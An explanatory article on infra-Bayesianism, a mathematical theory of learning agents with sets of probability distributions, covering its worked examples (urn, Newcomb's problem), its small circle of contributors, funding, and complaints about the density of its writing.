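# Infra-Bayesianism: how a theory of agents grew within a small research group

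## What infra-Bayesianism is and the problem it addresses

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world it cannot fully describe. An agent here is anything that takes actions, receives observations and prefers some outcomes to others, such as a person or a game-playing program. An ordinary Bayesian agent holds a single probability distribution over the ways the world might be and revises it as evidence arrives. An infra-Bayesian agent instead works with sets of probability distributions. It assigns no probabilities to the members of a set, and it chooses the course of action with the best worst-case result across the set.

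Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published the theory in August 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people want. Most of the theory of learning agents assumes that the true world is somewhere on the agent's list of possibilities, and *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents the work as a way around that assumption. Kosoy wants to prove theorems about how an AI system will behave, and a theorem that holds only in worlds much simpler than ours offers little reassurance.

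Most of the later work has come from the two of them and a few collaborators. Other researchers may stay away because of the mathematics, but that is hard to judge without some idea of what the mathematics is.

### The assumption behind Bayesian learning

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete account of how the world would respond to anything the learner might do. It gives each hypothesis a weight, and these initial weights are its prior. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that observation, then rescales the weights so that they again add up to one. This shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted the observation better.

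This works very well if the truth is on the list. Blackwell and Dubins proved that a learner that gives the true hypothesis any weight above zero will eventually predict its observations accurately, at least as long as it keeps choosing actions in the same way. Learning theorists use the term "realizability" for the assumption that the truth is on the list. When that assumption fails, the problem is non-realizable and the theorem no longer applies.

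The consequences can be mild or bad. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates both with a learner who watches coin flips and assumes that the coin has a fixed bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. After n flips with h heads, the learner gives the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. Suppose the flips alternate between heads and tails. The learner's estimate settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best that any fixed bias can do. Now suppose that the flips come in runs that double in length, starting with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails. After these fifteen flips the learner gives tails a probability of 11/17, but the next sixteen flips are all heads. By the end of that run it gives heads a probability of 2/3, but the next thirty-two flips are all tails. The error never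 goes away, because each run is longer than all the earlier runs combined.

Making the list of hypotheses longer doesn't avoid this. The agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so they can't be harder to compute than the agent itself, but the real world is harder to compute than the agent because it contains the agent. Gelb calls this irreflexivity. Kosoy made the same point in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI research podcast AXRP, saying that nobody can give you a reliable prediction of what you will do, because you might read it and do the opposite. The problem also arises between agents of similar power. If one agent has a perfect model of another, the second can't have a perfect model of the first, because that model would contain a perfect model of the second.

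A reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner doesn't always need to simulate the truth in order to find it. Take a learner who must work out which of two functions is assigning numbers to graphs. One function gives the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other, the other the size of the largest group with no joins at all. Both are intractable to compute in general. But the learner can simply ask about a graph in which every point is joined to every other, where the two answers are obviously different, and it has its answer. The reply under the post granted this and called such cases contrived. A list of hypotheses that somebody could actually write down, that a learner could feasibly search, and that also contained an exact description of the universe seems extremely implausible. I̶t̶

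 is a judgement about practicality and nobody has proved it, though for the physical world it is hard to see how it could be wrong.

Gelb also describes a betting game in which a Bayesian called Bob loses money because of the missing hypothesis. There are two yes-or-no questions, and Bob thinks each is equally likely to have either answer. Omega, a very good predictor, chooses which one to ask. Bob can bet on yes, bet on no or decline, and he gains $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. To Bob this looks like a coin flip at slightly better than even odds, so he bets. But Omega knows the answers and how Bob will bet, and asks a question he would get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would be right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, and he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. He could avoid this loss by adopting the strange belief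 that his own bet somehow changes the true answer.

### Sets of distributions and the worst case

Kosoy and Appel address this problem by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Imagine an endless sequence of zeros and ones in which every second bit is 0 and the others follow no pattern that any computer could reproduce. No hypothesis that an agent can compute describes the whole sequence, but the statement "every second bit is 0" is still true, simple and useful. An infra-Bayesian agent represents this statement as the set of all probability distributions that give those zeros probability one, whatever they predict about the other bits.

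Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't average over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy answered that the average is a single distribution, so it assigns definite probabilities to the other bits too. And since the agent must be able to compute that average, using it amounts to being certain that the whole sequence is simple, which using the set does not require. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921.

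A credal set is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. Closed means that the set includes its limit points. Convex means that along with any two distributions it includes every weighted average of them. Including these averages doesn't change the worst case, because an average of two distributions never gives a lower expected payoff than the worse of the two. With only two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities for one of them, such as 0.3 to 0.45. Statisticians and economists had long studied these sets under the name "imprecise probability", and Kosoy and Appel aimed to build a theory of learning agents on them.

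An example with an urn illustrates this. It adapts one that Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) developed in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* from a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion the agent doesn't know. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 1. If it isn't, the agent receives 1 for correctly naming the ball's colour, red or black, and nothing otherwise.

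The number of black balls, k, can be anything from 0 to 60. Each k gives one distribution, with probability 30/90 for red, k/90 for black and (60 − k)/90 for yellow. The agent's credal set contains all of these distributions and their averages.

Before the draw, the agent can compare two plans. If it plans to say "black", it wins on yellow and on black, so its expected payoff is (60 − k)/90 + k/90. The k cancels, leaving 2/3 for every possible urn. If it plans to say "red", its expected payoff is (60 − k)/90 + 30/90, which is 1 when there are no black balls and falls to 1/3 when there are sixty. Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value over the belief set, so it plans to say "black", which guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3.

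Diffractor and Vanessa use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst case. Murphy is a device for calculating guarantees, and the actual urn may be much more favorable. The rule can therefore choose the worse plan, since "red" would have been better if there were fewer than thirty black balls. A Bayesian who thought every k equally likely would be indifferent between the plans, because "red" also averages 2/3.

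### Why the obvious update fails

After the draw, the agent hears "not yellow". The natural way to update a set of distributions is to apply Bayes' rule to each one separately. Given k black balls, 30 + k balls remain possible, so red has probability 30/(30 + k) and black has k/(30 + k). As k goes from 0 to 60, the probability of red falls from 1 to 1/3 and that of black rises from 0 to 2/3. In the worst case, "red" is worth 1/3 and "black" is worth 0, so the maximin agent says "red", although it had planned to say "black".

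The agent knew that it might hear "not yellow" and had already decided what to do if it did, but it no longer wants to carry out that plan once it hears this. Decision theorists call such an agent dynamically inconsistent. If the agent is known to update in this way, its guarantee falls from 2/3 to 1/3 before the game begins.

Suppose instead that yellow pays nothing. Then "red" guarantees 1/3 beforehand and "black" guarantees 0, so the right plan is "red". After the agent hears "not yellow", the remaining balls and the two options are the same in both versions of the game, but the agent's original plans were different. A rule that depends only on the remaining balls therefore can't produce both plans. Hanany and Klibanoff make this argument with an urn of 120 balls and show that several standard ways of updating sets of distributions make the agent reverse at least one of the two plans.

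Diffractor and Vanessa encountered the same problem in an example with a coin. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It could be in either of two environments and has no probabilities for them. One pays 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. The other pays 0.5 on tails whatever the agent says, and on heads pays 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best plan is to always say "tails", which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.5. But if the agent updates on each environment separately after seeing heads, the two answers look equally good, even though a plan of switching to "heads" would cut the guarantee to 0.25.

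An agent could avoid the difficulty by fixing its entire plan at the start and never updating. Kosoy told Filan that credal sets are perfectly adequate for that. But a theory of learning needs to account for what an agent believes partway through, so the originators went beyond credal sets.

One can also reject the demand for consistency, on the grounds that an agent who knows the ball isn't yellow has no reason to care what yellow would have paid. With a single probability distribution, caring makes no difference, because the lost payoff adds the same amount to every option. With a set of distributions, the lost payoff varies from one distribution to the next and affects which is the worst. Giving up consistency here also means accepting an agent that would pay in advance to have its later choices taken away.

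### The infra-Bayesian update

The repair is to store two extra numbers with each distribution. An a-measure is a pair (λμ, b), in which μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor of zero or more and b is a constant offset, also zero or more. If f is the payoff in each outcome, the a-measure assigns it the value

λE_μ[f] + b,

where E_μ[f] is the ordinary expected payoff under μ. The scale keeps track of how probable the agent's present situation was to begin with. The offset records value from possibilities that observation has ruled out.

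The general form of an infra-Bayesian belief is an infradistribution, which is a suitable set of a-measures. The agent values a policy by the smallest value that any a-measure in the set gives it. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, state the update compactly. Let L equal 1 on the outcomes that fit the observation and 0 on the others, and let g be the payoff that the agent would have received. Each a-measure then changes as follows:

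(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g]).

The agent keeps only the part of the distribution that fits what it saw, without scaling it back up. It also adds to the offset the expected payoff of everything the observation excluded.

In the urn example, the original distributions each have scale 1 and offset 0. After "not yellow", the distribution for an urn with k black balls has scale (30 + k)/90, its original probability of "not yellow", and offset (60 − k)/90, its original expected payoff from yellow. Three of the possible urns illustrate the pattern.

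| Black balls | Scale λ | Chance of black | Offset b | Value of "black" | Value of "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 30 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The worst cases are again 2/3 for "black" and 1/3 for "red", so the agent says "black", as it planned. With separate updating, it rejected "black" because of the urn with no black balls, where saying "black" is certain to lose. But two thirds of the balls in that urn are yellow, so the agent was likely to have won already and would rarely have reached this point. The offset of 2/3 keeps that earlier chance of winning in the calculation. If yellow pays nothing, the offsets are all zero and the agent says "red" after updating, which also matches its plan.

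The last step rescales the whole set so that a payoff of 0 everywhere has value 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere has value 1, much as a Bayesian rescales probabilities to add up to one. The urn example needs no rescaling because its smallest offset is already 0 and λ + b equals 1 in every row. When the set contains only one distribution, the procedure gives Bayes' rule.

### What the agent is supposed to achieve

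An infra-Bayesian learner usually considers many partial hypotheses, with an ordinary prior over them but no probabilities within each one. To value a policy, it finds the worst case within each hypothesis and averages those worst cases using the prior's weights. Filan described the agent to Kosoy as more or less Bayesian about its hypotheses, with maximin applied within each one.

Regret measures how well such an agent learns. It is the gap between what the agent earned and what a stated benchmark strategy would have earned. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), the second part of Gelb's series on the theory, introduces the classical version with a bird that can step on any of three levers. Each lever releases seeds with its own fixed probability. The benchmark is a bird that knows these probabilities from the start, and the learner's regret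 is the expected number of seeds (discounted over time) that it misses because it has to learn them.

The infra-Bayesian version of regret replaces expected values with worst-case ones. A policy's regret under a partial hypothesis is how far its worst case falls short of the best worst case any policy can achieve under that hypothesis. In the urn example, the plan "red" has a regret of 1/3 and the plan "black" has none.

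Kosoy and Appel seek a single policy whose regret is guaranteed to become negligible, for every hypothesis on the agent's list, as the agent looks further and further ahead. In the long run, such an agent's guaranteed payoff matches that of an agent that knew the true partial hypothesis from the start. If the agent can learn only that every second bit of a sequence is 0, it will come to predict those bits correctly, but the theory gives no guarantee about the others. This is much weaker than what the Bayesian theorems provide when the truth is on the list, but it requires only that a true partial description be on the list, which is much easier to believe.

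Even this guarantee is impossible for some classes of hypotheses. Suppose that in one possible world stepping left on the first move leads to permanent bliss and stepping right to permanent misery, and that in another the directions are swapped. No policy has low regret in both, because the agent must take the first step before it can learn which world it is in, and that step can't be undone. Researchers call such irreversible mistakes traps and seek the guarantee only for learnable classes of hypotheses, meaning those for which some policy achieves low regret on every hypothesis. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), the real world is full of traps, and neither classical theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of how to handle them.

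A guarantee about a learner's long-run performance is of little use if the learner takes a billion years to reach that performance, so learning theorists also try to prove explicit bounds on how fast regret shrinks. In 2021 Kosoy told Filan that they had such bounds only for toy settings and wanted them for richer ones, including the problems now called robust bandits, in which each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcomes to every option.

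### Worlds that respond to the agent's policy

Some environments respond to what the agent would do, not only to what it does. Philosophers' standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent faces two boxes, one transparent and one opaque, and may take both or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put a large prize in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

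Aryal and colleagues use small payoffs, with 1 in the transparent box and a prize of 10. Whatever the predictor did, taking both boxes yields 1 more than taking one, so causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, recommends taking both. But agents who take both get 1, while agents who take one get 10. Evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own action as evidence about the world, gives the better answer here but goes wrong in other puzzles.

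Maximin alone does not help. If the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the prediction, taking one box might yield nothing, while taking both yields at least 1, so a worst-case reasoner takes both. Diffractor and Vanessa get around this with what they call the Nirvana trick, a rule added to the hypothesis that gives the agent an enormous or infinite reward if it ever acts contrary to the prediction. Murphy, who is looking for the worst case, will then never choose a false prediction. The payoff is therefore 10 for taking one box and 1 for taking both, so maximin now recommends one box.

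The added rule looks like a cheat, and Kosoy admitted to Filan that she introduced it as an ad hoc device. She defended it by saying that it agrees with everything the agent will ever see, because a perfect predictor never makes the mistake that would trigger the reward. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the fifth part of Gelb's series, gives a later and cleaner formulation, in which a false prediction counts as a logical contradiction. Probabilities may add up to less than one, with the rest being the probability of a contradiction, and a branch with no probability left can't be the worst case. The game is repeated, so the result concerns learning. An agent that has this hypothesis on its list must learn to take one box to keep its regret low.

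The same method handles counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing once the coin has landed heads. The infra-Bayesian agent pays, for much the same reason that it stuck with "black" in the urn problem.

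The method fails when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the big one only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take only that box. An agent that would take both finds the big box empty. Because it never sees the big box full, it never contradicts the prediction, and the trick has no effect. Kosoy and Appel call the condition that excludes such cases pseudocausality. Roughly, it requires that what happens not depend on the agent's choices in situations that have zero probability of arising. The method works again if the predictor instead goes by what the agent would do on seeing the big box empty.

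### The mathematics of the full version

The urn example needs only fractions, but the general theory needs more advanced mathematics, mainly because its agents act forever. Each possible future is an infinite sequence of actions and observations. There are uncountably many of these sequences, so defining probability distributions over them takes measure theory. The theory also uses topology, because the usual proof that a best policy exists relies on the space of policies being compact and on values varying continuously across it.

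Each belief set is made up of pairs, each consisting of a measure and a number. The space of these pairs is infinite-dimensional, so the theory uses functional analysis. Two different sets can give the same worst case for every payoff, and the originators wanted such sets to count as one belief. They therefore enlarge each set by adding every pair that leaves all its worst cases unchanged. To simplify this step, they allow measures with negative parts, or sa-measures, which appear in the intermediate steps but not in the results.

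Convex analysis gives a second description of the same objects, which Kosoy finds more elegant. It replaces the set with a function that takes each payoff to its worst-case value. For an ordinary probability distribution this function is linear, so a half-and-half mixture of two bets is worth the average of the two. For an infradistribution it is concave, so the mixture may be worth more than the average. In the urn, a bet on black alone has a worst-case value of 0, and so does a bet on yellow alone. Half a unit on each is worth 1/3 whatever the mix of colours, because black and yellow together always make up sixty balls. A form of Legendre–Fenchel duality connects the two descriptions, and many of the infra-Bayesian counterparts of familiar ideas in probability are easiest to define in terms of the function.

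Infra-Bayesianism also draws on the theory of reinforcement learning, including decision processes and regret bounds. The literature switched from maximising rewards in the 2020 posts to minimising losses in the newer ones, so maximin became minimax.

A newcomer can learn the theory in stages. The originators now recommend Gelb's five-part series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, over their own opening post. The series begins with ordinary reinforcement learning, then uses only credal sets until the final part, which introduces the more general beliefs to handle Newcomb's problem and similar problems.

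## Who extended the theory from 2020 to 2026

Kosoy and Appel wrote most of the new mathematics in infra-Bayesianism, and at least half of the other technical posts came from people with some tie to Kosoy, usually through a mentoring programme. Far more people have explained the theory or argued about it than have added to it. The work began with a paper that Kosoy wrote alone, a few years before the theory had a name.

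### Incomplete models

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, studied an easier problem than the one in the 2020 posts. A forecaster watches an endless sequence of observations and, after each one, gives a probability distribution over all future observations, but takes no actions. As in the later theory, it only has to get the simple features of a complicated world right, such as a rule that every second bit copies the one before it.

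An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over such sequences, roughly a credal set under an older name. The forecaster has a list of these models, which may be infinite. Kosoy proved that there is a forecasting method whose forecasts converge, with probability one, to every set on the list that contains the true distribution. This holds even if an adversary chooses the distribution from within such a set in response to the forecasts.

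This result is the counterpart, for partial hypotheses, of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem about Bayesian learners, but it gives a weaker kind of convergence. A Bayesian who has learned the true hypothesis can trust forecasts arbitrarily far ahead, whereas Kosoy's forecaster becomes reliable only over a time horizon fixed in advance.

The proof uses an imaginary betting market in which the forecasts are the prices. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are always prices at which the gamblers together make no net profit, so no single gambler can make unlimited profit. Kosoy then gives each incomplete model its own gamblers, whose bets are sure to pay off if the model is true. If the prices kept disagreeing with a true model, its gamblers would make unlimited profit, so the prices must come to agree with the model.

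None of this covers how to act, and the paper does not consider how much computing the method would need. Kosoy kept posting about incomplete models, and in 2020 Appel decided to combine the posts into one short one. They recount that the idea failed once they worked through the mathematical details. Kosoy then found a more general object that included the earlier ideas as special cases, and the short post grew into a sequence that took five months of work. The two said the sequence replaced all the previous posts about incomplete models. A version of the betting market appeared again in a 2025 paper about learners that do act.

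Kosoy and Appel said that Kosoy came up with almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel filled in the proof sketches and wrote everything up. Three other people commented on drafts or helped with the editing. Hoping to find collaborators, Kosoy and Appel also announced a group reading on a Discord server and promised newcomers plenty of work they could start right away.

### The main extensions

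For the first few years, the extensions appeared only as forum posts. The largest was infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which the agent reasons about which computations the universe runs, without privileging its own viewpoint. Academic papers came later. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) covered the problems now called robust bandits. Appel and Kosoy introduced that name in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which covered a wider class of decision problems. Kosoy and Pathak asked in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) which robust bandits a computer can learn to handle in a reasonable amount of time.

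Some of the forum authors below use pseudonyms.

| Date | Work | Author | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | The founding sequence | Kosoy and Appel | Forum |
| December 2020 to April 2021 | Three long follow-ups on infradistributions | Appel | Forum |
| November 2021 | Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Kosoy | Forum |
| March 2023 | A language for building up hypotheses about computations | Kosoy | Forum |
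| April 2023 | Infrafunctions and robust optimization | Appel | Forum |
| July 2023 | Infra-Bayesian logic | Participants in a mentoring programme | Forum |
| February 2024 | An interpretation of quantum mechanics within physicalism | Yegreg | Forum |
| May 2024 | Imprecise bandits, later called robust bandits | Kosoy | Preprint, then *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (2025) |
| May 2024 | Infra-Bayesian haggling, on bargaining between agents | hannagabor | Forum |
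| April 2025 | A non-monotonic version of physicalism | Marcus Ogren | Forum |
| April 2025 | Robust online decision making | Appel and Kosoy | Preprint, then the Conference on Learning Theory (2025) |
| May 2026 | A working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent | Aryal and colleagues | Preprint |
| October 2026 | Computational tractability of robust bandits | Kosoy and Pathak | Preprint |

Kosoy or Appel wrote eight of the thirteen entries. Kosoy wrote or cowrote all three papers that prove new theorems, and the only coauthors on those papers are Appel and Vinayak Pathak. An outside team wrote the implementation.

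Even the entries by other people often started from one of Kosoy's ideas. *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, for example, builds on Kosoy's sketch, in a running page of short notes, of how the theory might give meaning to the statements of a certain formal logic. It adds details and examples, and tries to repair some known problems, such as maps that should be continuous but aren't. It also goes through several mathematical settings for the logic and reports that none of them worked.

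### Counting the posts

A full count of posts is harder to slant than a list of highlights. On 26 May 2026, the *Infra-Bayesianism* tag on LessWrong, the forum that shares these posts with the Alignment Forum, had 69 posts. Some of them have very little to do with the theory. The one with the most votes is an essay by Eric Raymond about rationalism before LessWrong.

Sixty of the posts have a single named author. Appel wrote twelve of these, Brittany Gelb nine, Kosoy seven and David Matolcsi four, and twenty-one other people wrote the remaining twenty-eight. The other nine posts are joint work, and the list does not name their authors. Kosoy or Appel co-wrote at least three of them: the 2020 introduction, the announcement of their 2025 paper, and a job advertisement that also appears on Kosoy's profile. The two originators therefore wrote or co-wrote at least 22 of the 69 posts, or 32%. If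 they also co-wrote the other six joint posts, which is unlikely, their share would be 41%.

A third is less than one might expect for a theory with such a small group behind it, but the tag includes interviews, complaints and job advertisements as well as theorems. The table below sorts the posts into three kinds, mostly by their titles.

| Author | New technical work | Explanations, courses and interviews | Criticism, questions, calls and passing mentions | Total |
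|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy or Appel (at least) | 19 | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| Gelb | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Matolcsi | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone else | 10 | 13 | 11 | 34 |
| Total | 29 | 26 | 14 | 69 |

So the originators wrote about two thirds of the new technical work and hardly any of the explanations. This is partly an effect of how they divided up their posts, since seven of their nineteen are appendices full of proofs. Without the appendices they have twelve posts out of twenty-two, a little over half. On the other hand, their posts are much longer than other people's. Going by LessWrong's estimates of reading time, the new technical work takes 645 minutes to read, and 530 of those minutes, or 82%, are theirs. Appel's solo posts alone account for nearly seven hours. (I̶t̶ goes without saying that nobody reads seven hours of functional analysis in seven hours.)

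Some of the sorting is a matter of judgement. Gelb's posts count as explanations because they form a teaching series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, with proof appendices. But the final part handles Newcomb's problem more cleanly than the 2020 posts did, and one could fairly call that new. Moving that part and its appendix to the first column would lower the originators' share of the technical posts from 66% to 61%.

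The tag also leaves out Kosoy's short notes, where several of the ideas first appeared, and Kosoy's June 2025 announcement of a related paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning*. These gaps probably make the originators' share look smaller than it is.

A copy of LessWrong's list from April 2025 has 58 posts. By May 2026, twelve more had been added and one had dropped off. Gelb wrote nine of the twelve. The theory's originators, Kosoy and Appel, wrote none of them; they were still working, but their new results were now going into papers.

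### How other contributors arrived

Of the ten technical posts by other people, at least five have a visible tie to Kosoy. The post on logic and an earlier one by Yegreg on quantum logic came out of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Yegreg later wrote the post on quantum mechanics. Marcus Ogren, who wrote the one on non-monotonic physicalism, is Kosoy's spouse and had checked drafts of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. The fifth is an entry for a prize offered through ALTER, an Israeli charity where Kosoy directs AI research. There may be more, because it is rarely clear from a title how the author came to the subject.

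Kosoy has been recruiting for years. Kosoy's LessWrong posts include advertisements for someone to help communicate the theory (March 2022), a mathematician (April 2022), the ALTER prize (September 2022), and a MATS track on the foundations of agency (October 2023). The mathematician was to work on the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy's programme for proving alignment guarantees using learning theory. Infra-Bayesianism is one part of that agenda. *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* offered a remote position at ALTER, funded by the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme. Applicants needed a record of proving original, non-trivial theorems.

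Kosoy asked for the same thing three years later in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025). The planned programme would take two to four people for three months, with a stipend, weekly video calls and a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. Applicants would first take a test of several mathematics problems, and each participant would then choose a project from Kosoy's list. A typical project would be to write up an existing idea from the agenda in more detail, or more rigorously, than anyone had so far, perhaps with some basic results to prepare for later work.

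The newcomers' posts look the way they do partly because the programme asked them to develop Kosoy's ideas. That is a sensible way to train people, but it doesn't produce many independent lines of research. The 2025 programme never ran. Kosoy later added a note saying that there was no money for it that year and pointing applicants to another organisation's fellowship.

*Announcement: Learning Theory Online Course*, from January 2025, offered an easier way to start, with six weeks of lectures at the level of a university mathematics major. The lecturer, Gergely, has a mathematics PhD from Stanford and had worked with Kosoy on the agenda for two years. The course covered only the early topics leading up to infra-Bayesianism.

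### Money and staff

For most of this period, Kosoy had a few grants but no laboratory. Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, introduced Kosoy as a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Kosoy had spent over fifteen years in software engineering and had turned to alignment about seven years before the interview. Kosoy has explained that the title meant receiving MIRI's money without being an employee or knowing about its internal work. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future, also paid for some of the research. For the 2024 bandit paper, Kosoy had additional support from Effective Ventures and a scholarship from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

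Kosoy and Appel now work through the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which probably dates from 2024 or 2025. Kosoy's 2024 profile listed only MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, while the June 2025 version of Appel and Kosoy's paper gives CORAL as Appel's affiliation. Kosoy leads CORAL's research and is also a PhD student at the Technion in Haifa. Kosoy describes the doctoral research and the work for CORAL and ALTER as the same work.

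The best account of CORAL's finances is a funding request on Manifund, a crowdfunding website. In the request, titled *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for enough money to hire a third researcher for about a year. The team then consisted of Kosoy and Appel and had spent about $400,000 over the previous year. The request is undated but probably dates from 2025 or early 2026, since CORAL already existed and Pathak hadn't yet joined.

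The $400,000 came from five sources: MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor lottery managed by Effective Ventures, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund gave directly to Kosoy rather than to CORAL. ARIA's support is part of a £59 million programme, and its *Safeguarded AI* page lists Kosoy's project, hosted by ALTER, among twenty-two on the programme's theoretical side.

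Only part of this money went to infra-Bayesianism. The request lists three main areas of work: how learners can exploit the way the world is built out of parts, how agents can reason about their own thinking, and how several agents can learn about one another. Infra-Bayesianism appears by name only in the third. So about two funded researchers have worked on the theory, and they have also worked on other things.

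The request raised nothing on Manifund. That is weak evidence of what funders think of the theory, because several were already paying for CORAL's work. It does show that money was one limit on the group's size. Recruitment was another, since the first two items on Kosoy's list of ways the project could fail are not finding a suitable researcher and hiring one who isn't skilled enough.

CORAL seems to have grown anyway. In their October 2026 paper, Kosoy and Pathak list CORAL as Pathak's only affiliation and thank ARIA and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving for support. If Appel is still there, three people have a documented CORAL affiliation, though the paper doesn't specify whether Pathak is a permanent employee.

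The paper also had help from AI models, of a kind that wasn't available in 2020. Kosoy and Pathak spent months discussing the problem with OpenAI's models, and proved most of the hardness results and a first bound on regret themselves. They then gave their notes to GPT-6 Astra, which found the stronger bound that became the paper's main result. AI models also drafted the proofs in the appendix, over many rounds of corrections.

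## The view that dense writing kept readers out

Few people outside Kosoy's circle have added to infra-Bayesianism, and the simplest explanation is that hardly anyone could get through the posts. The people who argued this most forcefully wanted the theory to succeed. In March 2022 Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, joined Kosoy and Appel in advertising for someone to help explain the theory.

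Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, was interested in infra-Bayesianism because it offered a way to limit how much an agent loses through bad decisions. In 2016 MIRI researchers had published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Like infra-Bayesianism, it can cope when the truth isn't among the learner's hypotheses, but it limits only how wrong an agent's predictions can be. Demski thought limiting losses from bad decisions mattered much more for safety.

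### Readers who gave up

Demski had talked to several people who had "bounced off" the existing write-ups, and was tempted to conclude that nearly everyone did. Demski's own experience is better evidence, because few readers were better placed to learn the theory. Demski specialised in neighbouring problems, already believed in the theory and could put questions to its originators. Yet after working carefully through the first three posts and going back over the notes more than once, Demski still wasn't fluent enough to apply the ideas with any confidence, even when they seemed relevant to the work at hand.

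Three commenters had also tried and failed to understand the theory. One had "read" four of the posts (the quotation marks are the commenter's) and still couldn't say what an inframeasure was. Their best guess, which was wrong, was that the theory let you run Bayesian updates on your Bayesian updates. Another had a background in mathematics and had once been excited about rigorous work on alignment. The third thought Kosoy's interview with Filan was the first treatment of the subject they had been able to follow.

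Some readers admired the theory without being able to follow it. Under the opening post by Diffractor and Vanessa, one reader called the sequence a favourite among the year's work on the foundations of agency, "without actually understanding it". Another asked for a more polished write-up to include in a curriculum they were putting together. Lack of interest is unlikely to explain either case.

Demski also mentioned a forum post asking whether a big piece of progress, the 2021 work on physicalism, had been overlooked. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, begins with a summary that assumes the reader knows what an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is. Within a few lines it applies such hypotheses to pairs of computations and physical states, then introduces a "bridge transform" that works out which computations the universe runs. Anyone who had given up on the 2020 posts had little chance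 of following it. But the lack of response doesn't prove that dense writing kept readers out, since some people may have understood the summary and not cared.

The complaint soon reached mathematicians elsewhere. In *Infrabayesianism*, Rogers (2022) passed the advertisement on to a forum for category theorists, describing the theory as one of a few very advanced frameworks in AI safety that only a small number of people could follow. But Rogers had heard about the effort only the day before and wanted to learn the theory eventually, so the post repeats the complaint without confirming it.

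David Matolcsi gave the most striking number. Matolcsi had trained in pure mathematics and spent three months reading and thinking about the theory as a MATS fellow. In a review from February 2023, written near the end of the fellowship, Matolcsi reported that according to Kosoy only three people in the world fully understood the sequence. Matolcsi did not claim to be one of them. (A commenter asked who the third was, after Kosoy and Appel, and somebody suggested Matolcsi.)

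The remark is second-hand, and full understanding is a very high standard. Most people who use statistics couldn't prove the theorems behind it. Demski's trouble is stronger evidence for this view, because Demski only wanted to use the theory.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who published a long guide to the sequence in January 2021, also found it very dense and hard to understand fully. Shimi attributed this to the complexity of the theory and to links with earlier research that the posts mentioned quickly or left implicit. Shimi didn't blame the prose, and thought both originators were very good at giving the intuition behind each idea.

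One exchange under the 2022 advertisement suggests that clearer writing could have helped quite a lot. A commenter couldn't say what an inframeasure was, and someone replied by explaining the main idea in a few clear paragraphs. But the person who replied had forgotten why one can't simply update every distribution in the set, which is the problem the construction was built to solve.

### What one line asks of a reader

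Kosoy and Appel warned readers at the start that the sequence, like a mathematics textbook, had too many new concepts that built on one another for anyone to take in at a single sitting. The opening post is mostly informal, the second constructs the belief sets, and the third applies them to decisions.
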